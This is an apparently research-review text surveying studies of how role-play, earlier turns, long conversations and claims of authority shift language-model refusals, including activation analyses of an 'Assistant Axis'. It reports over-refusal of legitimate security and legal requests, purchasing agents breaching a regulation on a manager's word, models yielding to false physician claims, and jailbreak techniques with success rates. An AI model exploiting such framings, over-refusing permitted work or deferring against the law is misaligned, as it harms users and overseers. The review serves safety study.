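OpenAI reports jailbreak refusal rates only for cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as more robust over longer interactions. These rates cover cyber jailbreaks as a whole, so the effect of role-play is unknown, and they cannot be compared directly with results from AdvBench or HarmBench. Still, a 91.5% refusal rate is far from the near-total loss of refusals in the four small models. Role-play remains a weakness in some frontier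 models, but there is no good reason to assume that it defeats almost all of their refusals.

### Scripted speakers and earlier turns

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how strongly the scripted remarks in a staged dialogue influence a model, using a harmless task from the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. The model had to say which of several lines matched a reference line after scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. Two Llama models and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, almost never followed the group.

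Bose then told the models that they were taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment. The Llama models barely changed, but gpt-oss-120B now followed the group in 83.3% of the critical trials. It often stated the correct answer and then gave the group's, so the scripted speakers had not persuaded it that they were right. When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, the rate was 39.2%. The model seems to have inferred from the experiment's name what kind of scene it was in and produced the behaviour expected there, although Bose notes that the name may simply have worked as an instruction.

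Few technical questions are as clear-cut as the length of a line. If a user stages a chat in which two engineers blame the network for a slow web service, the model may have no obvious fact to contradict them with. Bose's result does not rule out that the staged dialogue strongly influences the model in such cases.

Real earlier turns can also affect a model's answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models 60 questions, each inviting one negative opinion about a class of institutions. Each question was worded identically whether it came first or followed another exchange. In one version, the model had just refused a larger demand on the same subject. People tend to agree more readily to a smaller request after refusing a larger one. The table shows how often four of the models answered fully.

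| Model | Question on its own | After a harmless factual question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Compared with asking the question on its own, the larger request helped with Opus 5 and hurt with the other three models. A harmless first question made all nine models less willing to answer, so the choice of baseline matters. Compared with conversations that began with a harmless question, the larger request appears to help with every model in the table.

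The effect was also narrow. Jordan selected the questions because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, and all were requests for an opinion. On requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant. A result from one model and one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how an earlier turn will affect other models or other kinds of question.

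### Characters and pressure in long conversations

Role-play often continues for many turns, and the character may become stronger or fade along the way. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving seven models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In each conversation, which lasted more than 100 rounds, the user either interviewed the character or asked for help with ordinary tasks such as travel plans and recipes.

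The researchers took ten histories of increasing length from each conversation, starting with an empty one, and added the same test questions to each history. The safety questions came from XSTest, which pairs harmful questions with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python script. With an empty history, models with a persona refused fewer harmful questions and more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the history grew, they refused more of the harmful questions and moved towards the level of the model without a persona. In the interviews, refusals of harmless questions also rose. Larger models showed smaller differences with and without a persona, though a gap remained in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

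The shift probably happened because the character faded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the model's default answers, and found 41% fewer with the full conversation history than with none. They suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character. This fading is good for safety but bad for a company that wants a tutor to keep asking questions instead of giving answers.

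In some individual replies, playing a character also made refusals harder to count. Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*, treated a question about shooting a politician as one about public embarrassment. It neither refused nor gave any help with violence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, partly on the grounds that Juno was nobody's personal assistant. This refusal reflected the character's temper at least as much as any concern about privacy. Without a persona, the same model explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world.

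Long conversations can also make models less safe. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with two initial requests, one medical and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. At first, 85% to 100% of responses were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth response and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

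The content of the conversation probably matters more than its length, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues filled the history with interviews and everyday tasks, whereas Salmani and Lewis filled it with repeated pressure and the model's own concessions. A classifier rated the simulated user's messages as milder over time, yet the model's responses kept getting worse. This fits the idea that earlier concessions influence later answers. However, a mild follow-up can still pursue the original goal, and the study relied on a single automatic judge.

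One or two follow-ups can be enough to draw an unsafe response from a model. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical conversations in which the user declares an intention to self-treat, the share of unsafe responses rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began safely, 24.4% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave fewer unsafe first responses than GPT-5.4 Mini, but more of its initially safe conversations turned unsafe. Scores on single requests therefore don't reliably predict how safely a model responds to follow-ups.

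Anthropic also tests whole conversations, with a Claude model playing the user. Its reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In the child-safety conversations, it responded appropriately throughout in 84% without a system prompt and in 100% in the chat service with the system prompt.

### When a changed answer is a failure

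A framing carries information that a model should sometimes respond to. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four frontier models to deflect 80 claims with one of three fallacies: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) or red herring (changing the subject). The claims ranged from plain facts, such as Argentina's victory in the 2022 World Cup, to political disputes and obvious falsehoods. The table shows refusal rates under four of the seven framings.

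| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coaching for debate students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stated wish to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The coaching frame removed nearly all the refusals, which a benchmark that counts only refusals would record as a successful jailbreak. But between 89.2% and 99.1% of the coaching responses, depending on the model, named the fallacy next to the example, which is what students need when they are learning to recognise manipulation. Taking the coach at their word carries little risk, because a dishonest user who deleted the label would gain only a weak argument that most people could write themselves.

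The requests in the safety-relay study are different. If a fictional expert gives working instructions for something dangerous, the instructions work just as well outside the story, and a false purpose can lead to serious harm. A changed answer is a failure when the framing leads the model to give harmful help that it rightly refuses when asked plainly. The model is right to change its answer when the stated purpose makes the request reasonable, the answer suits that purpose, and little harm follows if the user is lying. Many dual-use requests fall between these cases, and neither the refusal rate nor the presence of a label is enough to show whether the model answered them correctly.

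DeflectBench gives only limited evidence that the models understood the purpose. Claude refused more often when the user mentioned a political campaign than when the user openly wished to manipulate an opponent, which is hard to explain if it was weighing intent. The content of the claims mattered surprisingly little, with average refusal varying by only 11 points across all 80. The wording may also partly explain the labels, because the coaching prompts named the requested fallacy. GPT-5.5 produced fallacies without a label or disclaimer in 9.1% of responses when the prompt named or defined the fallacies, and in 48.9% when the user simply asked for a deflection. Kanke used two automatic judges, which agreed on labelling in 97.9% of cases, but did not check them against human judgements. The framings also changed the role, the stated purpose and the kind of output together, so the role of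 coach may not account for the whole effect.

The kind of output requested seems to matter a great deal. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. This is not necessarily a safety failure, because explaining how a type of fraud works can help people avoid it without giving fraudsters a message to send. A fair test of a framing should therefore keep the requested output fixed, because otherwise the framing may appear to have bypassed a model's safeguards when the model has only answered a safer question.

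Models can also fail to recognise a legitimate purpose. In the study of long conversations, Gemma 3 27B, playing the character Mary Sibley, initially answered a question about staging a massacre for a television programme. After 102 rounds it refused, even though the user had said that the scene was fictional. XSTest classes the question as safe, so this was an over-refusal. A measure that looked only for refusals of violent wording would have recorded it as an improvement.

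## Bosses, professionals and claims of authority

Users often tell a model who they are. A nurse mentions her ward, an office worker passes on an order from a manager, or a security tester explains that a system's owner has agreed to the test. Unlike novelists, these users want the model to believe them, and a true claim can make an otherwise suspicious request reasonable. In some experiments on such claims, models gave fuller answers to people with apparent authority, but in others they refused those people more often, even though the requests were legitimate.

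### What an unverified claim is worth

A claim about identity is evidence because honest and dishonest users tend to describe themselves differently. Someone who manages an office network will often mention the job when asking about a router because it is relevant. But an intruder can type the same sentence in a few seconds, and the model usually cannot check it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send.

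Bayes' rule shows how far the claim should move the model:

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | dishonest)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It depends on how often each group makes the claim, so a more impressive title matters only if it changes those frequencies.

Suppose 1,000 people ask how to reset a lost administrator password on an office router. Of these, 950 look after the router and 50 want to get into someone else's, so the odds that a user is honest start at 19 to 1. Of the honest users, 40% add "I manage this network". The table shows how the claim changes those odds if dishonest users make it less often than honest users, equally often or more often.

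| Dishonest users who make the claim | Honest users who make the claim | Likelihood ratio | Odds of honesty after the claim | Dishonest share of those who claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 380 of 950 (40%) | 4 | 76 to 1 | 1.3% |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 380 of 950 (40%) | 1 | 19 to 1 | 5.0% |
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 380 of 950 (40%) | 0.5 | 9.5 to 1 | 9.5% |

If dishonest users are as likely as honest ones to make a claim of authority, the claim should not change how much the model trusts the user. If they are twice as likely to make it, the claim counts against the user, even though more than 90% of the people who make it are telling the truth.

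The right response also depends on the stakes. Suppose the harm a dishonest user does with the answer is h times the benefit an honest user gets from it. Answering is then worthwhile on average if the odds that a user is honest exceed h to 1. If h is 50, the starting odds of 19 to 1 are too low, and the claim justifies an answer only if dishonest users seldom make it. If h is 10, the model should answer a user it knows nothing about but refuse one whose claim has lowered the odds to 9.5 to 1. If h is 5,000, none of these claims is enough to justify an answer.

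The likelihood ratio can also change over time. If people learn that a certain sentence gets better answers, dishonest users will copy it, so a claim is likely to become weaker evidence the more it improves a model's answers. Criminals have already told models that they owned the systems they were attacking.

### Clinicians, patients and caregivers

Some of the clearest evidence that models answer professionals differently comes from medicine. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They asked 41 models five questions about each version, three times per question, and collected 35,055 answers.

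The models advised seeing a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. The gap varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave this advice in 18% of answers to clinicians and 86% of answers to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 93% and 94%. Statements that the model was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice, appeared in 6% of answers to clinicians and 14% of answers to the other two groups.

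Models also gave clinicians more detail. When they mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they included a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians but in only 4 of 82 answers to patients and caregivers. They usually named lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder, to patients who asked about medication, but seldom volunteered it. When asked in general terms what they would recommend, they named it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they named it in 91%, 83% and 79%.

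Answering professionals and patients differently is often sensible. A psychiatrist gains little from advice to consult a specialist, and a dose is more useful to someone who can prescribe the drug. But patients can't ask about a drug they don't know exists, so a cautious answer can leave out something important.

The audit does not isolate the effect of a job title. The clinician versions used the shorthand of medical notes and named the diagnosis, while the patient versions were casual and misspelled, so models may have responded to the writing as much as to the role. The percentages are also imprecise, since pairs of human coders agreed on whether an answer advised professional help only 77% of the time. That disagreement probably doesn't explain a gap of 29 points.

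A professional claim can also make answers less accurate. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (*Why LLMs Give In*, 2026) asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions, then contradicted each correct answer with a false statement. The models gave way in 9.0% of cases when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user claimed to be a layperson. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the researchers estimated that the odds of giving way were 2.62 times as high for physicians, 2.19 times for medical students and 1.23 times for nurses.

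Some deference to a physician is reasonable, because physicians are right about medicine more often than laypeople. But expertise doesn't seem to explain why a medical student should be so much more persuasive than a nurse. The ranking suggests that the models had learned to associate certain titles with authority and were not weighing expertise carefully. Deference is also least useful here, because the model had already given the right answer and the user offered a false one.

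### Famous names and senior colleagues

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model defers to authority, as people are known to do. They asked GPT-4o mini to call the user a jerk, a request that would do little harm if the model complied. It complied in 72% of conversations when the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised it would help, and in 32% when the user attributed the promise to someone with no knowledge of AI.

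The matched control makes this a good test. Both versions contained a third person and a promise, so neither the extra text nor the mention of a conversation can explain the difference. But GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and refusing a mild insult the user has requested is not a central safety rule. The researchers now call the study preliminary.

In their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) used requests that models have better reason to refuse. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs, and tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations, again with matched controls. Authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, and the seven principles together raised it from 35.3% to 51.3%. All three models reasoned before they answered,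 and they were not immune to persuasion even though their reasoning sometimes identified the attempt.

The follow-up is stronger evidence than the insult experiment, though the 10-point effect of authority should not be read as typical. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which leaves the most room for persuasion. They also warn that the effect of each principle depended on how they worded it. In both experiments the authority was a famous person, so neither measured what happens when users describe their own credentials.

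Rank within an organisation has a smaller effect. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) paired roles such as manager and employee, or lead developer and junior developer, and had one simulated person make an unsafe request of the other. Across six models, harmful compliance was about 2 to 4 percentage points higher when the requester had the higher rank. GPT-5's rate, for example, was 7.4% when the request came from a superior and 5.2% when it came from a subordinate.

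These differences are small compared with the error of the automatic judge, which matched human annotators in about 83% of cases. But all six models moved in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Within each of three model families, the larger model showed a smaller effect. An instruction not to defer to rank brought GPT-5's harmful compliance close to zero for both superiors and subordinates, but helped small open models much less.

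### Managers who override a rule

An employer's instruction, unlike a professional's claim, comes with an expectation of obedience. Companies build assistants to follow instructions from staff. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied what happens when such an instruction conflicts with a law. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The system prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation, and the suppliers that met it charged nearly twice as much as those that didn't.

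The researchers varied the fine for breaking the regulation and added different kinds of pressure. When a manager gave permission to use any supplier, the models never chose a certified one in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A cost-cutting policy from the board reduced compliance even more consistently.

The mistake in this experiment was to treat the manager's authority as covering a state regulation, which no manager can waive. The manager may well have had the authority to choose suppliers. A model therefore has to judge both whether a person has authority and what that authority covers, since even a genuine system administrator can ask for something the company's own rules forbid. The Bayesian calculation helps only with judging whether the person has authority.

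Employees who claimed authority for themselves met more resistance. With a small fine in place, GPT-OSS-120B followed the regulation in 67% of trials when an employee said that they knew the rule and were making the decision anyway. When the employee mentioned an urgent deadline instead, it did so in 9%, and no other model did so more often. This suggests that an open challenge to a rule makes some models more likely to follow it, while an ordinary business reason does not.

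The prompts in these tests stated the regulation as a fact without telling the model to obey it, which probably made the regulation easier to ignore. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of 10 or 15 points mean little. An explicit instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked raised rule-following by 76 points in Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 in GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure.

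### Claims that lead to more refusals

Models don't accept every claim of authority. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, a 2026 study, tested five systems with users who claimed to be the model's own developer. None accepted the bare claim, and ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral explained that they could not verify it from the conversation. Ignoring a claim in this way treats it as no evidence either way, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Other experiments found that making a claim left honest users worse off than saying nothing.

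The best-known evidence comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the competition, all from defenders with permission to do the work. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that contained an authorisation claim, such as a statement that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

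Students may have been more likely to mention their authorisation when a request sounded dangerous, which would raise the refusal rate even if the claim itself had no effect. To check this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote prompts without the claim and sent them again. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks, so the claim probably caused much of the difference. But the researchers describe the rewriting as rephrasing refused prompts, and some of those would get an answer on a second attempt even if unchanged, so the control is imperfect.

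The claims seemed to increase refusals most when the prompt also contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Models refused 50.0% of prompts with both a claim and such a word, compared with 28.7% of those with the word alone. But judging from the published percentages, only about ten prompts had both, so the 50% figure is weak evidence. Claims appeared in only about one prompt in twenty. Another limitation is that a program identified claims and refusals by searching for set phrases, and it counted vague answers as refusals.

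Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such justifications with jailbreaks. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. It also used models from 2024, namely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

The same pattern appeared in newer small models that a law office might run on its own computers. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues tested four models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer on 1,000 prompts that sound harmful but are benign (*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, June 2026). They sent each prompt in three versions: alone, with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer, and with a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court.

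In English, both claims increased refusals in three of the four models, and the supreme-court claim usually had the larger effect. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a claim, and adding one barely changed that number. The researchers then repeated the supreme-court test in French and German. The table shows their total counts across the five topics.

| Model | French: no claim | French: supreme court | German: no claim | German: supreme court |
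|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Apertus, an openly developed Swiss model, refused 18 times as many French prompts when they included the claim to be a supreme court lawyer, but fewer than twice as many German ones. The claim is no more suspicious in French than in German, so the model was probably reacting to patterns in its training data. The claim's effect on Llama was not weaker in German.

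Kucherenko and colleagues also did not test a neutral opening sentence of similar length, so some of the increase may come from adding any sentence about a legal case. Jordan's experiments on earlier turns make this plausible, because even a harmless first question made models less willing to answer the next one. The keyword search for refusals could also miss indirect ones. Even so, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the lawyers' claims than after an explicit jailbreak, whereas an honest lawyer would expect the jailbreak to be refused more often.

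### Newer tests of security work

Recent tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, give a very different impression from the student competition. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security tasks involving the websites of government, healthcare, power and transport organisations, with prompts that presented the work as a professional engagement. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 refused 62%.

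The researchers then asked the models why they had gone ahead. The models often cited authorisation, and for the more difficult tasks 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the prompt did not state. Explanations given afterwards are poor evidence of what caused a decision, but these show how readily a model can supply a legitimate purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 asked for proof of authorisation, but only after it had helped. Jones and colleagues point out that such proof is easy to forge and conclude that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation.

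*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* found much the same in 400 agent runs on four models. Whenever a model refused, it complied after one repeated statement that the testing was authorised.

Agents in both studies rarely refused work presented as professional, but neither study compared the same tasks with and without the claim. The studies therefore don't show how much the claim contributed, and the agents might have accepted many of the tasks anyway. It would be wrong to conclude from them that authorisation claims used to backfire and now work.

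Tests with ordinary questions suggest that recent models refuse fewer legitimate security requests to begin with. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, put 150 real questions from a security forum to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The models fully answered nearly all the clearly benign questions. When the user's authorisation was unclear or the answer could serve an attacker, they answered fully in 75.3% of cases. The comparison with the competition study is rough because the questions and scoring differ, but if a model already answers most honest users, a claim of authority can do less to help or harm them.

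### Why claims help in some tests and backfire in others

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. In the clinician audit, models answered most people, and the audit recorded how they advised them. The persuasion experiments used requests that models were supposed to refuse, so compliance counted as failure. The competition and legal studies used legitimate requests, so refusal counted as failure. The same model could easily defer to a famous name in a request it should refuse and also distrust a real lawyer with a legitimate request.

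The domain probably matters too. Doctors are a large and obvious group of users, and a model that mistakes a patient for a doctor will often just give a more technical answer. Someone who falsely claims permission to test a network may be trying to break into it. In terms of the router example, security claims may have both a lower likelihood ratio and higher stakes. But no study here measured how often honest and dishonest users make these claims, so we can't tell whether the extra refusals were proportionate. Every refusal in the competition looks like an error because all the students were honest, but a model also has to respond to dishonest users who might send the same words.

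The age of the models can explain only some of the difference. Newer commercial models have had different safety training, and OpenAI's move towards judging the answer instead of the prompt should make a suspicious-sounding justification matter less. But Gemma 4 is also recent, and its refusals roughly doubled when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Model size and the details of safety training may matter more than the year of release.

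In long sessions, a model's earlier replies can also influence whether it answers. Yang and colleagues placed invented exchanges before the ambiguous security questions. The models fully answered 81.0% of the questions when these exchanges showed the Assistant agreeing to the same request, and 57.8% when they showed it refusing. This 23-point gap is more than twice the gap between prompts with and without a claim in the student competition. In a smaller comparison, agreement to an unrelated request also led to more answers than a refusal did. An agent that accepts a claim of authorisation at the start of a job may therefore continue more because it has already cooperated than because of the claim.

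A longer conversation doesn't by itself make models more permissive. Earlier turns can provide grounds for suspicion as well as a record of cooperation. When Yang and colleagues led up to a request through an explanation, a feasibility check and a limited example, the share of full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Vijjini and colleagues found that the influence of rank was strongest early in a conversation and then faded slightly.

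Some claims of authority may backfire because of past abuse. Many jailbreaks include false claims of authority, and developers collect jailbreaks to train refusals. A phrase such as "I am a security researcher" could therefore become a refusal trigger of the kind that Xue and colleagues described. This would explain the refusals of benign legal prompts and the uneven results across languages, since safety examples are unlikely to be equally common in every language. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies examined the training data.

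Ping and colleagues found a related effect with false evidence. When a user challenged a correct medical answer without citing a source, the models gave way in 8.7% of cases. When the user cited invented guidelines from a fictitious organisation, the rate fell to 5.7%, and the models checked the evidence more in their reasoning. But when the false statement came in the user's opening question, the invented guidelines made the models more likely to accept it.

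A direct test would reuse the paired design that Chowdhury and colleagues applied to role-play, but with a claim of authority as the framing and a neutral sentence of equal length as an extra control. A useful claim would reduce refusals of legitimate requests without increasing compliance with harmful ones. Dishonest users would soon copy any wording that worked, so developers who want to give real testers more help need evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check.

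## What changes inside the model

When a framing gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, the request may no longer register as harmful, or it may still register as harmful without leading to a refusal. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers have studied the activations of open models to tell them apart. Most of their findings suggest that the harm still registers.

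### Measuring a trait inside a model

To find the direction for a trait, researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, one with the trait and one without. They record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose formal letters average (5, 2) and casual notes average (1, −1). The direction for formality is then (4, 3), which has length 5. To measure a new text, researchers project its activation h onto that direction:

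projection = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A text with activation (3, 1) scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 3. The letters average 5.2 and the notes 0.2, so the text falls slightly on the formal side of the midpoint, 2.7.

Subtracting removes whatever the two sets have in common. But if the formal letters are also longer, the direction will mix formality with length. Researchers therefore also test a direction by steering, which means adding some of v to the activations while the model writes, and check whether the text becomes more formal. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so even a direction that passes this test may not be the only one that would.

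Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### A map of 275 roles

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues applied this method to characters. They gave 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, to three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role they wrote five descriptions and asked the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They dropped the answers that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest. If a model sometimes played a role fully and sometimes played it while still calling itself an AI, they averaged the two kinds of answer separately.

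The researchers then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. The table shows the five roles at each end.

| Model | Nearest the Assistant end | Farthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
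| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

The roles had similar positions along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The next most important direction varied more between models. It separated collective beings such as swarms from individuals in Qwen and Llama, but informal roles from systematic ones in Gemma.

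The default Assistant lies almost at the edge of the map. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was only 0.03 from the end. On the other leading directions it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of averages:

Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

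At the middle layer of each model, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction of the map. The map's directions accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects what the replies were about and how they were worded.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered models that had only been pre-trained towards the Assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with the work of therapists and consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. In its summary of the research, Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may inherit properties from such professions. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects a character that the model has already learned.

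*Where is the Mind?* (April 2026) called the evidence for such a persona space promising but limited, because it came from a single study of smaller open models. Part of the result has since held up. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and its English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

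They also built an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of Swahili's low similarity to English. Languages with less text on the web tended to have less similar axes, and in those languages the default Assistant also lay farther from the Assistant end of the English axis. The published map is therefore best read as a map of the models in English. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant under a role-play jailbreak, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points.

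### Why an engineer and a ghost are different cases

The role in "You are a senior engineer" is close to the model's default persona, while the role in "You are a ghost" is far from it. Engineers are among the five nearest roles only in Gemma, but the nearest roles in the other two models include reviewers, analysts and consultants, whose work is similar enough that an engineer is unlikely to be far away.

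Models also play the two kinds of role differently. Lu and colleagues gave models 50 roles near the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, and asked them questions like "Who are you?" The models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen gave its real name and developer. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Without steering, an expert role therefore seems to be a job that the Assistant does, not a different character. This may be why such roles change the depth and vocabulary of an answer more than its correctness, although the studies of expert roles did not measure activations.

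The distance also matters for safety. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 conversation openings, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The farther the model's first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first answer lay near the Assistant, harmful answers very rarely followed. But correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained, and the character also matters. Angels and demons lie about equally far from the Assistant, but demons led to more harmful answers.

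Steering gives better evidence of cause. Without steering, jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. When the researchers steered the models towards the Assistant, harmful answers became much less common. Refusals rose only slightly in some models, because the models usually stayed on the topic and gave a harmless answer instead. Activation capping is a gentler form of steering that acts only when a model has moved too far from the Assistant.

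Technical conversations tend to keep a model near the Assistant end. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, help with coding or writing caused little movement, while conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI caused a lot. The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far that reply had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). This suggests that a model's position depends more on the current message than on its earlier position. It could also help explain why the characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested faded over long conversations about ordinary tasks.

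Playing a character and writing about one may be more alike than they first seemed, and may depend partly on the same machinery inside the model. Danilov and colleagues found that the default Assistant and story-writing had few features in common. They also built an axis between the Assistant and role-play in their small Gemma model. Features linked to narrative moved the model along this axis, whether or not role-play normally activated them.

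A professional role does not guarantee safety, however. Chowdhury and colleagues overcame refusals with framings that placed requests in professional and scholarly settings. They did not measure where those framings fall on the Assistant Axis, so a framing might remove refusals without moving the model far from the Assistant.

### Whether the harm still registers

Chowdhury and colleagues examined what changed inside their four models when role-play removed refusals. Using their pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they measured activations at the text of the request and at the markers that open the Assistant's turn, which the model processes just before it starts to answer.

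In each place, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. Call the result r when the requests stand on their own and δ when they are inside the framing. The score is the inner product of the two, divided by the squared length of r:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast between harmful and harmless requests is as strong along its original direction as it was without the framing. A score of 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction. The table gives an invented example in two dimensions.

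| | At the request | Where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average, no framing | (5, 4) | (3, 5) |
| Harmless average, no framing | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| r | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Harmful average, framed | (7, 5.5) | (6, 3) |
| Harmless average, framed | (4, 3) | (5, 3) |
| δ | (3, 2.5) | (1, 0) |
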